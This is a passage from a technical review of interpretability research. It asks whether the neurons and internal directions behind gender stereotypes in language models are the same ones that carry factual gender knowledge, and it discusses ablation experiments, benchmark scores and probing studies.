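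The lens also shows only which words a neuron affects, not when it is active. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) describes a neuron whose top words are all professions. Its activation was 3.39 on "A woman works as a" and 0.14 on "A man works as a". That neuron responds to gender, but a search for gendered words among its top and bottom tokens could easily miss it.

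### Scoring the choice between "she" and "he"

The grammar neurons appear on the lists because the score measures the probability of the expected word, and a model can only give "she" a high probability if it predicts a subject pronoun. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that purely grammatical patterns, such as the agreement in "these books", also depend on a few neurons in the top layers. The filter that Dai and colleagues used would not remove the grammar neurons in GKnow, because it removes neurons that matter for only some of the prompts, and all 41 pronoun templates call for a subject pronoun.

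Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, argue that plain integrated gradients are unsuitable for studying bias, because bias concerns the difference between two answers. Their version, written here for $m$ steps, replaces the probability of one answer with the gap between the probabilities of both:

$$\text{IG}^2(w) = \frac{w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \left| P_{\text{she}}\left(\tfrac{k}{m}w\right) - P_{\text{he}}\left(\tfrac{k}{m}w\right)\right|}{\partial w}$$

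This only partly solves the problem. Imagine a neuron that promotes all subject pronouns and so raises "she" from 0.2 to 0.4 and "he" from 0.1 to 0.2. The plain score for "she" is 0.2. The gap score is 0.1, because the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.2, even though "she" is still twice as likely as "he". A score based on the change in the log ratio of the two probabilities would be zero, as it should be for a neuron that doesn't affect the choice between the two pronouns.

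Ranking GKnow's neurons by that ratio would be a much better test of whether facts and stereotypes share gender neurons. If the overlap between "sister" and "nurse" stayed near 70, grammar could not explain it.

Subject pronouns are irrelevant when the answer is a gender word such as "female", yet the stereotyped and factual lists still share 57 neurons in Llama and 76 in Olmo. This gives some reason to think that grammar does not fully explain the overlap. However, some of those neurons may raise "female" and "male" together whenever the expected answer is a gender.

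### Other searches for gender neurons

Several other groups have recently looked for neurons behind gender or stereotypes, but none of the studies below compared stereotyped with factual gender.

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) applied a gap score to three models and seven kinds of bias, including gender, religion and age. In one prompt, the model fills the blank in "[___] are always too sensitive", and the score compares "Women" with "Men". The paper then compared the top 500 neurons for each kind of bias. On average, 35 to 44 percent of the gender neurons were also among the top neurons for each other kind of bias. The shared fill-in-the-blank format may explain some of this overlap, and some of the overlap in GKnow. The overlap between languages was lower, at 7 to 31 percent. Gamboa and colleagues think the amount of training text in each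 language matters. But the model also has to produce different words in each language, which would fit the effect of answer type in GKnow.

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, started from the idea that models store stereotypes the same way they store facts. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to 1,018 stereotypes, 102 of them about gender, in BERT models, and report that small groups of neurons are responsible for the stereotypes. They did not check whether the same neurons also handle words like "sister". D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, compared stereotyped words with anti-stereotyped and unrelated ones in GPT-2 small and a small Llama model, but did not test factual gender either.

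*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) comes closer to an answer. It looks for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, using one set of sentences built around gendered terms and another built around adjectives with gender associations. That is nearly the contrast between facts and stereotypes, but the paper doesn't report how many neurons were found with both sets. The sentences with adjectives can also state the person's gender outright, so they don't isolate stereotypes.

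You et al. found most of their neurons in the earliest layers, whereas all of GKnow's published examples are in the last third of the network. The difference in methods probably explains this. You et al. measured how active neurons are over whole sentences, which picks out neurons that respond to gendered words as the model reads them. Dai et al. score neurons only at the position where the model predicts the answer. If Veloso and Schütze did the same, their lists leave out whatever happens at the word "nurse" itself. Neurons specific to stereotypes would be most likely to appear there, because by the time the model chooses between "she" and "he", stereotypical and factual gender both have to affect the same two words.

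Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, used both stereotypes and facts to search for gender-related neurons. They took 2,000 biographies of people in stereotypically male professions and 2,000 from stereotypically female ones, and averaged GPT-2 large's internal vectors over each set. They fed each average back into the model and switched off each neuron in turn. The "male stereotype" neurons were those that affected words such as "he", "father" and "king" more than "she", "mother" and "queen". The biographies reflected stereotypes, but most of the scoring words were factually gendered.

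On a test where the model had to identify the gender of the person in a biography, switching off a single "female" neuron reduced accuracy on women from 95 to 14 percent and barely changed accuracy on men. Switching off 11 neurons reduced accuracy on women to 3 percent. On an Indian benchmark of stereotypes, switching off the same 11 neurons reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences from 61 to 50 percent, which means it had no overall preference. The model's original accuracy of 95 to 98 percent on the biographies suggests that they contained explicit cues such as names or pronouns, since professions alone are rarely such a reliable guide. If so, the neurons that seemed a good target for removing stereotypes were also ones the model needed to recognise women whom the text had identified as women.

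## What happens to gender knowledge when bias neurons are switched off?

An engineer could try to stop Llama from associating nurses with women by switching off the neurons that contribute most to the answer "female" after "nurse". Veloso and Schütze tried this on Llama and Olmo, and also measured the effect on words with a factual gender, such as "sister".

The researchers ranked neurons by attribution on one GKnow task, in which the model predicts a gendered word after a stereotyped noun, and set the top 10 or top 50 to zero. They chose this task because someone trying to remove bias would search for neurons with stereotyped prompts, and because the two other benchmarks in the experiment mostly call for nouns and adjectives instead of pronouns. Fifty neurons are about 0.01 percent of those in Llama.

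### The effect on stereotypes and facts

Each GKnow test prompt expects a pronoun or a gender word as its answer. Judging by the published percentages, 80 of the prompts are stereotyped and 182 are factual. For each prompt, Veloso and Schütze compared the probabilities of the expected answer, its opposite-gender counterpart, and a neutral word, either "they" or "person". The three figures add up to 100, so if the expected answer is "she", a value of 67.66 means that the model gives "she" 67.66 percent of the total probability it gives to "she", "he" and "they".

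The table shows the averages before and after switching off 50 neurons. The last column leaves out the neutral word and gives the expected answer's share of the two gendered answers.

| Model and prompts | Expected answer | Opposite gender | Neutral word | Expected share of the two gendered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotyped | 67.66 → 47.03 | 28.90 → 23.81 | 3.43 → 29.16 | 70% → 66% |
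| Llama, factual | 91.49 → 79.86 | 7.17 → 12.38 | 1.33 → 7.77 | 93% → 87% |
| Olmo, stereotyped | 63.66 → 56.26 | 26.62 → 31.11 | 9.72 → 12.63 | 71% → 64% |
| Olmo, factual | 90.07 → 82.80 | 7.95 → 13.49 | 1.98 → 3.71 | 92% → 86% |

Switching off the bias neurons made both models less confident about both stereotypes and facts. Before, Llama ranked the expected answer first on all 182 factual prompts. Afterwards, it ranked the opposite gender first on 10 and the neutral word first on 9. Olmo's errors rose from 2 to 12.

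In Olmo, switching off the top 10 neurons lowered the expected answer on stereotyped prompts to 56.29, almost the same as with 50 off. On factual prompts, the expected answer fell to 85.52 with 10 neurons off and to 82.80 with 50. Switching off the extra 40 neurons therefore removed some factual knowledge without making the model's average answer less stereotyped.

These averages may understate the damage to factual knowledge. The researchers picked neurons that matter for gender words, and in Llama few of those also matter for pronouns. Judging by task sizes, about 60 percent of the factual prompts call for a pronoun, compared with half of the stereotyped ones. The factual average therefore includes a larger share of prompts that these neurons probably affect less.

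### Less biased, or just less gendered?

Veloso and Schütze also measured the gap between the probabilities of the masculine and feminine answers. This is the only measure they could use on DiFair, which doesn't specify an expected answer for each sentence. These models predict text from left to right, so they used only the DiFair sentences in which the missing word comes last, of which 63 have no gender cue and 49 have one. The gaps below are in percentage points.

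| Test set | Llama | Reduction | Olmo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKnow, stereotyped | 21.81 → 7.45 | 66% | 17.09 → 11.01 | 36% |
| GKnow, factual | 43.77 → 18.03 | 59% | 40.01 → 23.37 | 42% |
| DiFair, no gender cue | 6.48 → 2.23 | 66% | 9.63 → 4.78 | 50% |
| DiFair, gender cue | 45.57 → 15.30 | 66% | 48.26 → 26.74 | 45% |

In Llama, the gap shrinks by 59 to 66 percent on all four test sets. A method that removed only bias would shrink the gap only on the first and third.

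The size of the reduction is misleading, though, because the gap also shrinks when both probabilities fall by the same proportion, which doesn't make the model any less biased.

Most of the change on Llama's stereotyped prompts is of this kind. The expected answer fell by 20.6 points, but its share of the two gendered answers only went from 70 to 66 percent. If that share had stayed exactly the same, the rise of the neutral words alone would have lowered the expected answer to

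$$\frac{67.66}{67.66+28.90}\times(47.03+23.81)\approx 49.6$$

which accounts for 18.0 of the 20.6 points. A shift from the stereotyped gender towards the other one explains the remaining 2.6. Llama actually preferred the opposite gender on fewer stereotyped prompts than before (14 instead of 17), while its preferences for the neutral word rose from 0 to 24.

By the same calculation, about half of the 11.6-point fall on factual prompts went to neutral words and the other half, 5.7 points, to the wrong gender. By this measure, switching off Llama's "stereotype" neurons changed its choice between the genders more for factual words like "sister" than for stereotyped words like "nurse". In Olmo, neutral words accounted for much less of the change, and the shift between genders was about the same for stereotypes (5.3 points) and facts (5.7 points).

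All these shares are ratios of averages. Averaging each prompt's own ratio could give somewhat different shares, especially for stereotyped prompts, where the model strongly prefers the expected answer on some and the opposite answer on others.

Moving to neutral words could still be an improvement, since "The nurse said that they" avoids guessing a gender. But part of the shift is a loss of competence, and some of it may be a loss of pronouns in general. Of the 41 pronoun templates, 20 end in "isn't" or "doesn't", where "they" is ungrammatical, as in "The nurse is nice, isn't they". "Person" is also not a sensible answer to a question about someone's gender.

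### Random neurons and "stereotype-only" neurons

Veloso and Schütze tested whether switching off any 50 neurons would have the same effect by switching off 10 and then 50 random neurons in Llama. No average moved by more than 0.02 points, which rules out that possibility. But this is an easy test to pass, because a random neuron rarely contributes much to a given prediction. A stricter test would switch off 50 neurons that matter for a task unrelated to gender.

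As another control, Veloso and Schütze looked for neurons specific to stereotypes. They selected neurons in Llama that appeared only in the set for predicting gender words from stereotyped nouns, and switched off the top 50. The score for the expected answer rose very slightly, from 67.67 to 67.96 on stereotyped prompts and from 91.50 to 91.78 on factual ones, and Llama's top answer did not change on any prompt. If bias had its own neurons, switching them off should have reduced the stereotyped answers and spared the factual ones.

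So the neurons that have a real effect on stereotypes seem to be the ones that also matter for other gender tasks. This is probably the best evidence for entanglement in the ablation experiment, but it has a weakness. Of Llama's top 100 neurons for this task, 57 are also in the top 100 for factual nouns, which leaves at most 43 that could be specific to stereotypes. If the researchers compared lists of that length, they must have gone below 100th place to find 50 stereotype-specific neurons. Neurons ranked that low have low attribution scores, so switching them off would do little whether or not they were specific to stereotypes. Comparing shared and unshared neurons with similar scores would avoid this problem.

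### Using the average instead of zero

Veloso and Schütze repeated the experiment with each neuron set to its average activation, which keeps any contribution the neuron makes regardless of the prompt. The table shows the expected answer under both methods, again with 50 neurons.

| Model and prompts | Unmodified | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotyped | 67.66 | 47.03 | 61.52 |
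| Llama, factual | 91.49 | 79.86 | 88.20 |
| Olmo, stereotyped | 63.66 | 56.26 | 49.77 |
| Olmo, factual | 90.07 | 82.80 | 57.53 |

In Llama, setting the neurons to their average values does much less damage than setting them to zero. On stereotyped prompts, the expected answer's share of the two gendered answers falls to 66 percent with either method, but the neutral word rises to only 7 percent with averaging, compared with 29 percent with zeroing. This suggests that the top neurons make gendered words more likely on every prompt, and that zeroing them raised "they" and "person" mainly by removing this constant effect. On factual prompts, the expected answer's share falls from 93 to 90 percent with averaging and to 87 percent with zeroing.

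Olmo showed the opposite pattern. Setting 50 neurons to their averages lowered its stereotype score by 13.90 points and its factual score by 32.54. The model preferred the wrong gender on 23 of the 182 factual prompts and the neutral word on another 26. Taken at face value, this is the study's strongest evidence that removing bias also destroys factual gender knowledge.

This result may be weaker evidence about gender than it seems. The loss on facts was just 3.24 points when only the top 10 neurons were set to their averages, and 7.27 points when all 50 were set to zero. For some of the other 40 neurons, the average must therefore be a more harmful value than zero. One possible explanation is that a few neurons have rare but enormous activations, which pull their averages far from their normal values. Fixing such a neuron at its average would add a large, inappropriate vector to the residual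 stream on every prompt. Olmo also preferred the unrelated word in 22 of the 104 sentences tested, up from 13, on StereoSet, a benchmark in which each sentence has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion.

### What follows about shared function

The ablations support the weakest reading of entanglement, that biased and factual gender predictions share some neurons. Veloso and Schütze chose the bias neurons without using factual prompts, but switching them off still changed the answers to factual prompts, while switching off random neurons did not.

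These results are weaker evidence on whether the two predictions depend on the same signal inside those neurons. If they do, weakening the signal should reduce both preferences by the same proportion. Preference is best measured here as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two gendered answers, because the residual stream determines that quantity directly. With 50 neurons set to zero, Llama lost 20 percent of its preference on stereotypes and 27 percent on facts, and Olmo lost 32 and 25 percent. These numbers also come from averages, so they are rough. The proportions are similar enough to fit a single shared signal, but two separate signals that each lost about a quarter of their strength would produce the same result.

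Switching off 50 neurons at once also doesn't show what each one does. Every neuron might contribute to both "nurse" and "sister", or some might contribute mostly to stereotypes, some mostly to facts, and some to gendered words of any kind. Switching them off one at a time or in small groups, and recording the effect on each type of prompt, would help distinguish these possibilities.

A failed ablation also can't show that bias and knowledge are inseparable, since a more selective method might still separate them. Veloso and Schütze conclude, more narrowly, that ablation is an unreliable way to remove gender bias, and their results support that.

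### How a bias benchmark scores the damage

After 50 neurons in Llama were ablated, the model preferred the stereotyped answer on 52.5 percent of stereotyped prompts, down from 79 percent. This is close to the 50 percent that many bias tests treat as ideal, but Veloso and Schütze warn that benchmarks of this kind can hide a loss of gender knowledge.

StereoSet shows how large the problem can be. D'Souza gives the formula for its overall score, called iCAT:

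$$\text{iCAT} = \text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

SS is the percentage of sentences in which the model prefers the stereotypical word to the anti-stereotypical one, and LMS is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful word to the unrelated one. A model that never preferred the unrelated word and had no overall preference for stereotypes would score 100.

Veloso and Schütze do not report this score, but their percentages are enough to estimate it. The unmodified Llama preferred the stereotypical word in 68 of the 104 sentences, the anti-stereotypical word in 21 and the unrelated word in 15. SS excludes those last 15 sentences, so it is 68/89, or 76.4 percent. LMS is 89/104, or 85.6 percent. The score is therefore 85.6 × (100 − 76.4) / 50, or about 40. The next table compares this score with the percentage of factual GKnow prompts on which the model preferred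 the expected answer.

| Model | Estimated StereoSet score | Factual prompts with the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, unmodified | 40 | 100% |
| Llama, 50 neurons set to average | 40 | 99% |
| Llama, 50 neurons set to zero | 46 | 90% |
| Olmo, unmodified | 38 | 99% |
| Olmo, 50 neurons set to zero | 44 | 93% |
| Olmo, 50 neurons set to average | 56 | 73% |

In both models, the version that lost the most gender knowledge gets the best score. The version of Olmo that gives the expected answer on only 73 percent of factual prompts scores higher than all the others, even though the score is supposed to penalise nonsense and this version chose the unrelated word most often. However, each rise of about 6 points comes from only three more sentences in which the model preferred the anti-stereotypical word, and Veloso and Schütze found no statistically significant change in the probability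 of the stereotypical word when they switched off Llama's neurons. Even so, a developer who looked only at this score would have no reason to suspect that the model had lost gender knowledge.

The two halves of DiFair show the same pattern within a single benchmark. Llama's gap on sentences without a gender cue is only 2.23 points, but its gap on sentences with a cue, where the model should favor one gender, has fallen from 45.57 to 15.30.

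Several studies that report success in switching off bias neurons did not test for this kind of damage. Liu and colleagues used StereoSet's measures to conclude that their method made models fairer while preserving their language ability. Voria and colleagues suppressed stereotype neurons in BERT models, then measured perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and performance on software engineering tasks such as detecting rude comments and classifying requirements. They found little loss, but a model could do well on all of these measures even if it no longer associated "sister" with "female".

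Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, searched for bias neurons by comparing activations on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "A man approached the officer on the street" and the same sentence with "woman". They scored each neuron by the average absolute difference in its activation. For gender, this selects neurons that respond differently to "man" and "woman". The gender of these words is factual, so there is little reason to expect the neurons to be specific to bias. The score also doesn't distinguish neurons that push towards the stereotype from neurons that push against it, and the researchers found that switching off the selected neurons sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it.

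They report that Llama-3.2-1B kept 99.49 percent of its general abilities on average, and conclude that bias and capabilities use separable circuits. They measured those abilities with tests of text prediction, general knowledge, science questions and common sense, none of which is designed to test gender knowledge. In the Llama models, they switched off neurons for religion, age and race. They switched off gender neurons only in another model, Salamandra-2B, and did not run the ability tests on it afterwards. Their results therefore don't rule out severe damage to gender knowledge.

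### An ablation that changed almost nothing

Some attempts to switch off stereotypes have smaller effects. D'Souza tried two ways of finding stereotype "neurons" in GPT-2 small, and also used one of them on Llama 3.2 1B. These "neurons" were individual numbers in the input word vectors and in the output vectors of attention heads and MLP blocks, rather than hidden units inside MLP blocks.

In the first method, D'Souza looked for activations that were much larger when a StereoSet sentence ended in the stereotypical word than when it ended in either alternative. Some were more than 700,000 times as large. D'Souza then set the top 100 of each type to zero, one at a time, and measured the effect on the stereotypical completion's log-likelihood. The average reduction was at most 0.03 percent, and the largest was 0.71 percent. Between 41 and 51 percent of the ablations made the stereotypical completion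 more likely. The huge ratios probably mean very little, since dividing an ordinary activation by one that is almost zero gives an enormous number.

For the second method, D'Souza trained a classifier to tell stereotypical sentences from anti-stereotypical ones using the attention heads' outputs. Its accuracy was 73 percent for GPT-2 and 80 percent for Llama. Removing about 5 percent of the numbers from the classifier's input reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza set the 400 most important numbers to zero inside the models, the share of sentences in which the model preferred the stereotype fell only from 55.97 to 55.85 percent in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 percent in Llama.

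D'Souza attributes this to redundancy. If many parts of the model contribute to the same direction in the residual stream, removing some of them leaves the rest of the signal in place. A classifier trained only on the vectors for the input words also reached 73 percent in GPT-2, so those vectors already contain much of the information, and later layers can still use it.

A simpler possibility is that the classifier relied on information that the models do not use when they choose a word. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and two other models of similar size. They found that the layers where classifiers best detected stereotype-related information came much earlier than the layers with the most influence on the output, by 36 to 53 percent of the model's depth. D'Souza selected numbers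 that were useful to a classifier, while Veloso and Schütze selected neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer, so it is not surprising that only the second selection had a large effect when switched off.

The measured effect also depends on the benchmark. Zeroing 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8b lowered the expected answer by 20.63 points on GKnow's stereotyped prompts but by only 2.66 on StereoSet, so D'Souza might have found a larger effect with prompts that ask for a pronoun or a gender word. D'Souza also did not test words like "sister", so it is unclear whether the models' gender knowledge changed more than their stereotypes, which changed little.

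## Do they use the same internal direction for gender?

A single component can carry several signals, so the ablations did not show whether stereotyped and factual predictions depend on the same signal. A more direct test is to compare the directions in which words like "sister" and "nurse" move the residual stream.

The usual measure of how closely two directions match is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a high value is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the comparison has to be made well before the output, because some sharing at the output is unavoidable.

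### Gender directions in word embeddings

The idea of a gender direction comes from word embeddings, older models that store one vector for each word regardless of the sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional vectors learned from Google News. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", did the same with nine other pairs, such as "daughter" and "son", and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They then measured stereotyping by how far the vector for a supposedly neutral word, such as "nurse", points along this direction, $g$.

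They also checked how well the pairs sorted words that people consider gendered. Online workers suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that reflect stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football". The researchers kept 100 of each and counted a word as feminine if its vector was closer to "she" than to "he". This matched the workers' view for 92 percent of the definitional words and 89 percent of the stereotyped ones. The averages across all ten pairs were 88 and 86 percent. "Mary" and "John" were an exception, matching on only 75 percent of the definitional words but 87 percent of the stereotyped ones, which is a small further reason to hesitate before counting names as factual.

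These results are consistent with a shared direction, but two separate signals could also produce them. In a two-dimensional example, "sister" could be (2, 0), "nurse" (0, 1), and "she" minus "he" (1, 1). Both words would then point partly towards "she", even though they are perpendicular to each other. Replacing "she" and "he" with "daughter" and "son" doesn't avoid the problem, because the vector for "daughter" may encode stereotypes as well as the word's definition.

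The embedding also contained information about whether a word's gender was part of its meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a second direction that separated words like "brother" from words like "nurse". They could therefore remove the gender direction from neutral words only:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w - (w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

After a further adjustment to the gendered pairs, "nurse" was equally close to "she" and "he", while "sister" remained feminine.

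Gonen and Goldberg (2019) replied in *Lipstick on a Pig* that removing the gender direction mostly hides the bias. For example, "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly towards each gender, excluding a list of words gendered by definition, and had an algorithm divide the 1,000 words into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5 percent accuracy, down from 99.9 percent before the removal. A classifier trained on 1,000 words to predict these associations was 89 percent accurate on 4,000 others, down from 98 percent.

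Stereotype information therefore extends beyond the gender direction. However, some of the remaining information may be about topic. The most masculine words included "rookie" and "training camp", so a classifier could do well by recognising sports vocabulary. The experiment also doesn't show whether a language model would use the remaining information to choose a pronoun, since an embedding has no later layers that could use it.

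### Working backwards from the answer

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) developed observable propagation, a method that uses a transformer's weights to find the directions the model uses for a task. Veloso and Schütze cite Dunefsky and Cohan's result as a sign that bias and factual gender are entangled.

The method starts from a task written as a difference between word scores, such as the score of "she" minus the score of "he". At the output, this difference depends on how far the final vector points along $d = u_{\text{she}} - u_{\text{he}}$. The next step is to find the direction that matters further back. If some part of the model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, then

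$$d\cdot(Wx) = (W^{\top}d)\cdot x$$

so the relevant direction in the input is $W^{\top}d$. Suppose $d$ is (1, 0) and $W$ turns an input $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(2x_2, x_1)$. The input (3, 5) becomes (10, 3), which gives a preference for "she" of 10. Here $W^{\top}d$ is (0, 2), and its product with (3, 5) is also 10. The calculation shows that this part of the model uses only the second number of its input.

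An attention head is linear if we treat its attention weights, which determine how much it takes from each position, as fixed. For a route through head $A$ and then head $B$, the direction is $W_A^{\top}W_B^{\top}d$. MLP blocks are not linear, so Dunefsky and Cohan approximate each one by its slope at an input where the block's output favours neither gender. At more extreme inputs, the slope can be close to zero.

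### Predicting pronouns and occupations from names

Dunefsky and Cohan applied the method to GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model with 24 layers and 2,048-dimensional vectors. In one task, the model had to predict "she" or "he" after a sentence containing a name such as "Jane" or "Mike". In the other, it had to continue sentences like "My friend Jane is an excellent". For the second task, the difference was the total score of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" minus that of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor".

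To find the routes that mattered, the researchers replaced the output of a chain of components with its output for a name of the other gender and measured how much the answer changed. Important routes for both tasks began at the name and passed through the same two attention heads, one in layer 6 and one in layer 9. At the start of this route, the directions for pronouns and occupations had a cosine similarity of 0.966. When the route began one step earlier, at an MLP block in layer 1, the similarity was 0.977.

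These values are very high. For comparison, the direction for choosing between "she" and "he" and the direction for choosing between "her" and "him" had a similarity of 0.952 along two similar routes. By this measure, the direction for guessing that Jane is a nurse is at least as similar to the direction for calling her "she" as the two pronoun directions are to each other.

The directions also predict the model's behavior. On 600 prompts with gendered names, the name's position along the occupation direction explained 88 percent of the variance in the occupation score ($r^2 = 0.88$). The names fall into two groups with very different average scores, so any direction that separates the groups well would give a high $r^2$. But the words at either end of the direction confirm that it represents gender. In about a million tokens of ordinary text, the highest values were mostly for female names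 such as "Rita" and "Catherine", and the lowest included "husband", "brother", "son" and "his". A direction derived from job stereotypes therefore also picks out words that are factually gendered.

The directions may be similar partly because both tasks use the same heads. If a head passes on little except one quantity, any two tasks carried back through it will produce similar directions. The tasks would still both depend on that quantity along this route, but the similarity would be weak evidence of a special link between them. A useful control would be to carry an unrelated difference, such as "Democrat" minus "Republican", back through the same two heads.

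Even with a similarity of 0.966, the directions are about 15 degrees apart. A change to the name's vector that is perpendicular to the pronoun direction could therefore alter the occupation score without changing the pronoun score, at least along this route. To have the same effect on the occupation score, it would need to be almost four times as large as the most efficient change ($1/\sin 15° \approx 3.9$), so it would be more likely to disturb other things.

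### Moving a name along the bias direction

Similar directions suggest that changing one prediction will change the other, and Dunefsky and Cohan tested this. They paired each of 300 prompts containing a male name with one containing a female name, and measured how far apart the two names were along the occupation direction in layer 6. They then shifted the male name's vector by that distance, which moved "Mike" to Jane's position along this direction and left everything else unchanged. They also tried moving the name twice as far. The table gives the average scores, where positive values favour "she" or the stereotypically female jobs.

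| Task | Female name | Male name | Male name, moved once | Male name, moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 5.01 | −2.95 | −0.55 | 4.88 |
| Pronoun | 5.04 | −5.14 | not reported | 4.88 |

The larger move closed 98 percent of the gap between male and female names on both tasks. A pronoun score of −5.14 means that "he" is typically about 170 times as likely as "she". After the move, "she" was about 130 times as likely as "he", even though the direction came from occupations. This result is much stronger evidence of a shared signal than the cosine similarity, because it comes from changing the model's internal state and seeing how it answers.

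The smaller move closed only 30 percent of the occupation gap. If the model were linear and used only this direction, the move would have closed the whole gap. Dunefsky and Cohan attribute the shortfall to non-linearity, but the name's vector may also contain gender information in other directions, which would still indicate a man. Moving twice as far may outweigh that information by making "Mike" more feminine along this direction than "Jane" is.

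Dunefsky and Cohan describe the experiment as debiasing and conclude that similar interventions may inevitably make a model worse at choosing pronouns. But they added the bias direction instead of removing it, which made the model treat Mike as a woman. An unbiased model would predict the same jobs for Mike and Jane and still call Mike "he". They also intervened before the later layers, where the model might process pronouns and occupations separately.

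### From gender to stereotype, or from stereotype to gender?

Dunefsky and Cohan selected the important routes using a single pair of prompts, so other names or sentences might have led to different routes. A larger limitation is that their test has the model predict a job from a gendered name, whereas in the usual example of bias, a model predicts "she" from "nurse".

Gender bias and factual gender knowledge should share some internal mechanisms when the cue is a name. A model can apply stereotypes about women's jobs to Jane only if it has some indication that Jane is a woman, and the simplest source is the signal it already uses for pronouns. With "nurse", the model could instead learn that "she" often follows the word, without representing the nurse as female in the way it represents a sister.

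Running observable propagation on "nurse" and "sister" wouldn't by itself show whether bias and factual knowledge use the same internal direction for gender. Both prompts have the same answer, so the method would give the same direction for both along any route made only of attention heads. The prompts could still differ in which routes matter, and the two words' vectors might not point along the same direction to begin with.

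Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested something close to the second possibility. They trained a BERT model on 508 Dutch books and fitted a linear classifier to its vectors for 60 pairs of gendered words. The classifier separated masculine from feminine words with over 92 percent accuracy, and its weights defined a gender direction. They then measured where professions fell along that direction in short sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). They counted a result as correct if the profession's vector fell on the side that matched the gender of the sentence's subject.

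Accuracy was much higher when the person's gender matched the stereotype. So the professions' vectors reflected stereotypes along a direction fitted to factually gendered words. Explicit words such as "vrouw" often failed to override those stereotypes. This is some evidence that stereotypes and facts share a direction when the stereotyped word is the cue. However, the gendered words used to fit the direction may carry stereotypes too. The unmarked Dutch names for professions are also historically masculine, which may explain part of the model's strong tendency to place them on the male side. The position of "loodgieter" along the direction also doesn't show that the model uses that direction to choose a pronoun.

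### Probes that separate bias from factual gender

The probes that Limisiewicz and Mareček trained on BERT and ELECTRA provide evidence for partly separate signals. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring", and hid the noun, the pronoun or both. To measure a noun's bias, they hid the pronoun and calculated how much revealing the noun changed the model's preference:

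$$\text{bias} = \ln\frac{p(\text{he}\mid\text{noun shown})}{p(\text{she}\mid\text{noun shown})} - \ln\frac{p(\text{he}\mid\text{noun hidden})}{p(\text{she}\mid\text{noun hidden})}$$

One probe was trained to predict this number from the change in the vector at the hidden pronoun. A second was trained to predict factual gender (−1 for "she", 0 for "they" and 1 for "he") from the change at the hidden noun when the pronoun was revealed. Both probes rotated the vectors in the same way, but each had its own weights for the resulting dimensions. Training pushed most weights to nearly zero, so the remaining ones showed which dimensions each probe used. Predictions of factual gender correlated with the true values at 0.93 or higher in all three models. For bias, the correlation was 0.88 in BERT base and 0.95 in BERT large, but only 0.45 in ELECTRA.

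To find out whether the models used these dimensions, Limisiewicz and Mareček removed them from the last layer. In one version they removed every bias dimension, and in the other they kept those with a larger weight in the factual probe. They then measured how strongly 26 gendered nouns, such as "king", and 104 neutral nouns, mostly professions, affected the choice of pronoun. The table shows how much of the typical effect (the root mean square) remained.

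| Model | Dimensions removed | Effect left, gendered nouns | Effect left, neutral nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | all bias dimensions | 69% | 52% |
| | only those weighted more for bias | 78% | 60% |
| BERT large | all bias dimensions | 72% | 72% |
| | only those weighted more for bias | 92% | 76% |
| ELECTRA | all bias dimensions | 27% | 58% |
| | only those weighted more for bias | 81% | 71% |

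Removing all the bias dimensions weakened factual gender in every model, so the two signals overlap. In ELECTRA, it affected words like "king" more than neutral nouns, even though the researchers had used neutral nouns to find those dimensions. It also cut ELECTRA's accuracy at choosing pronouns for women from 62 to 28 percent, in passages that usually give a name. But when the researchers kept the dimensions that mattered more for factual gender and removed only the rest, that accuracy returned to 64 percent, and in all three models the effect of neutral nouns fell by more than the effect of gendered ones. If there were only one signal, no choice of dimensions to remove should have had this selective effect, unless weakening the signal affects strong and weak preferences differently.

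The two probes may exaggerate how separate the signals are because they were fitted on different kinds of predictions. The bias probe used vectors from which the model predicts a pronoun, while the factual probe used vectors from which it predicts a noun. In GKnow, the components and neurons a model uses depend much more on the type of answer than on whether the answer reflects a stereotype or a fact. Some dimensions that appear specific to bias may therefore be specific to predicting pronouns. A fairer comparison would fit both probes at the hidden pronoun, one with nouns like "king" and the other with nouns like "nurse".

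This objection applies less to the removal experiment because it measured pronoun predictions after both kinds of noun. However, the removal was only modestly selective, and Limisiewicz and Mareček acknowledge that some bias remained. Limisiewicz and colleagues later built a debiasing method on the same distinction.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

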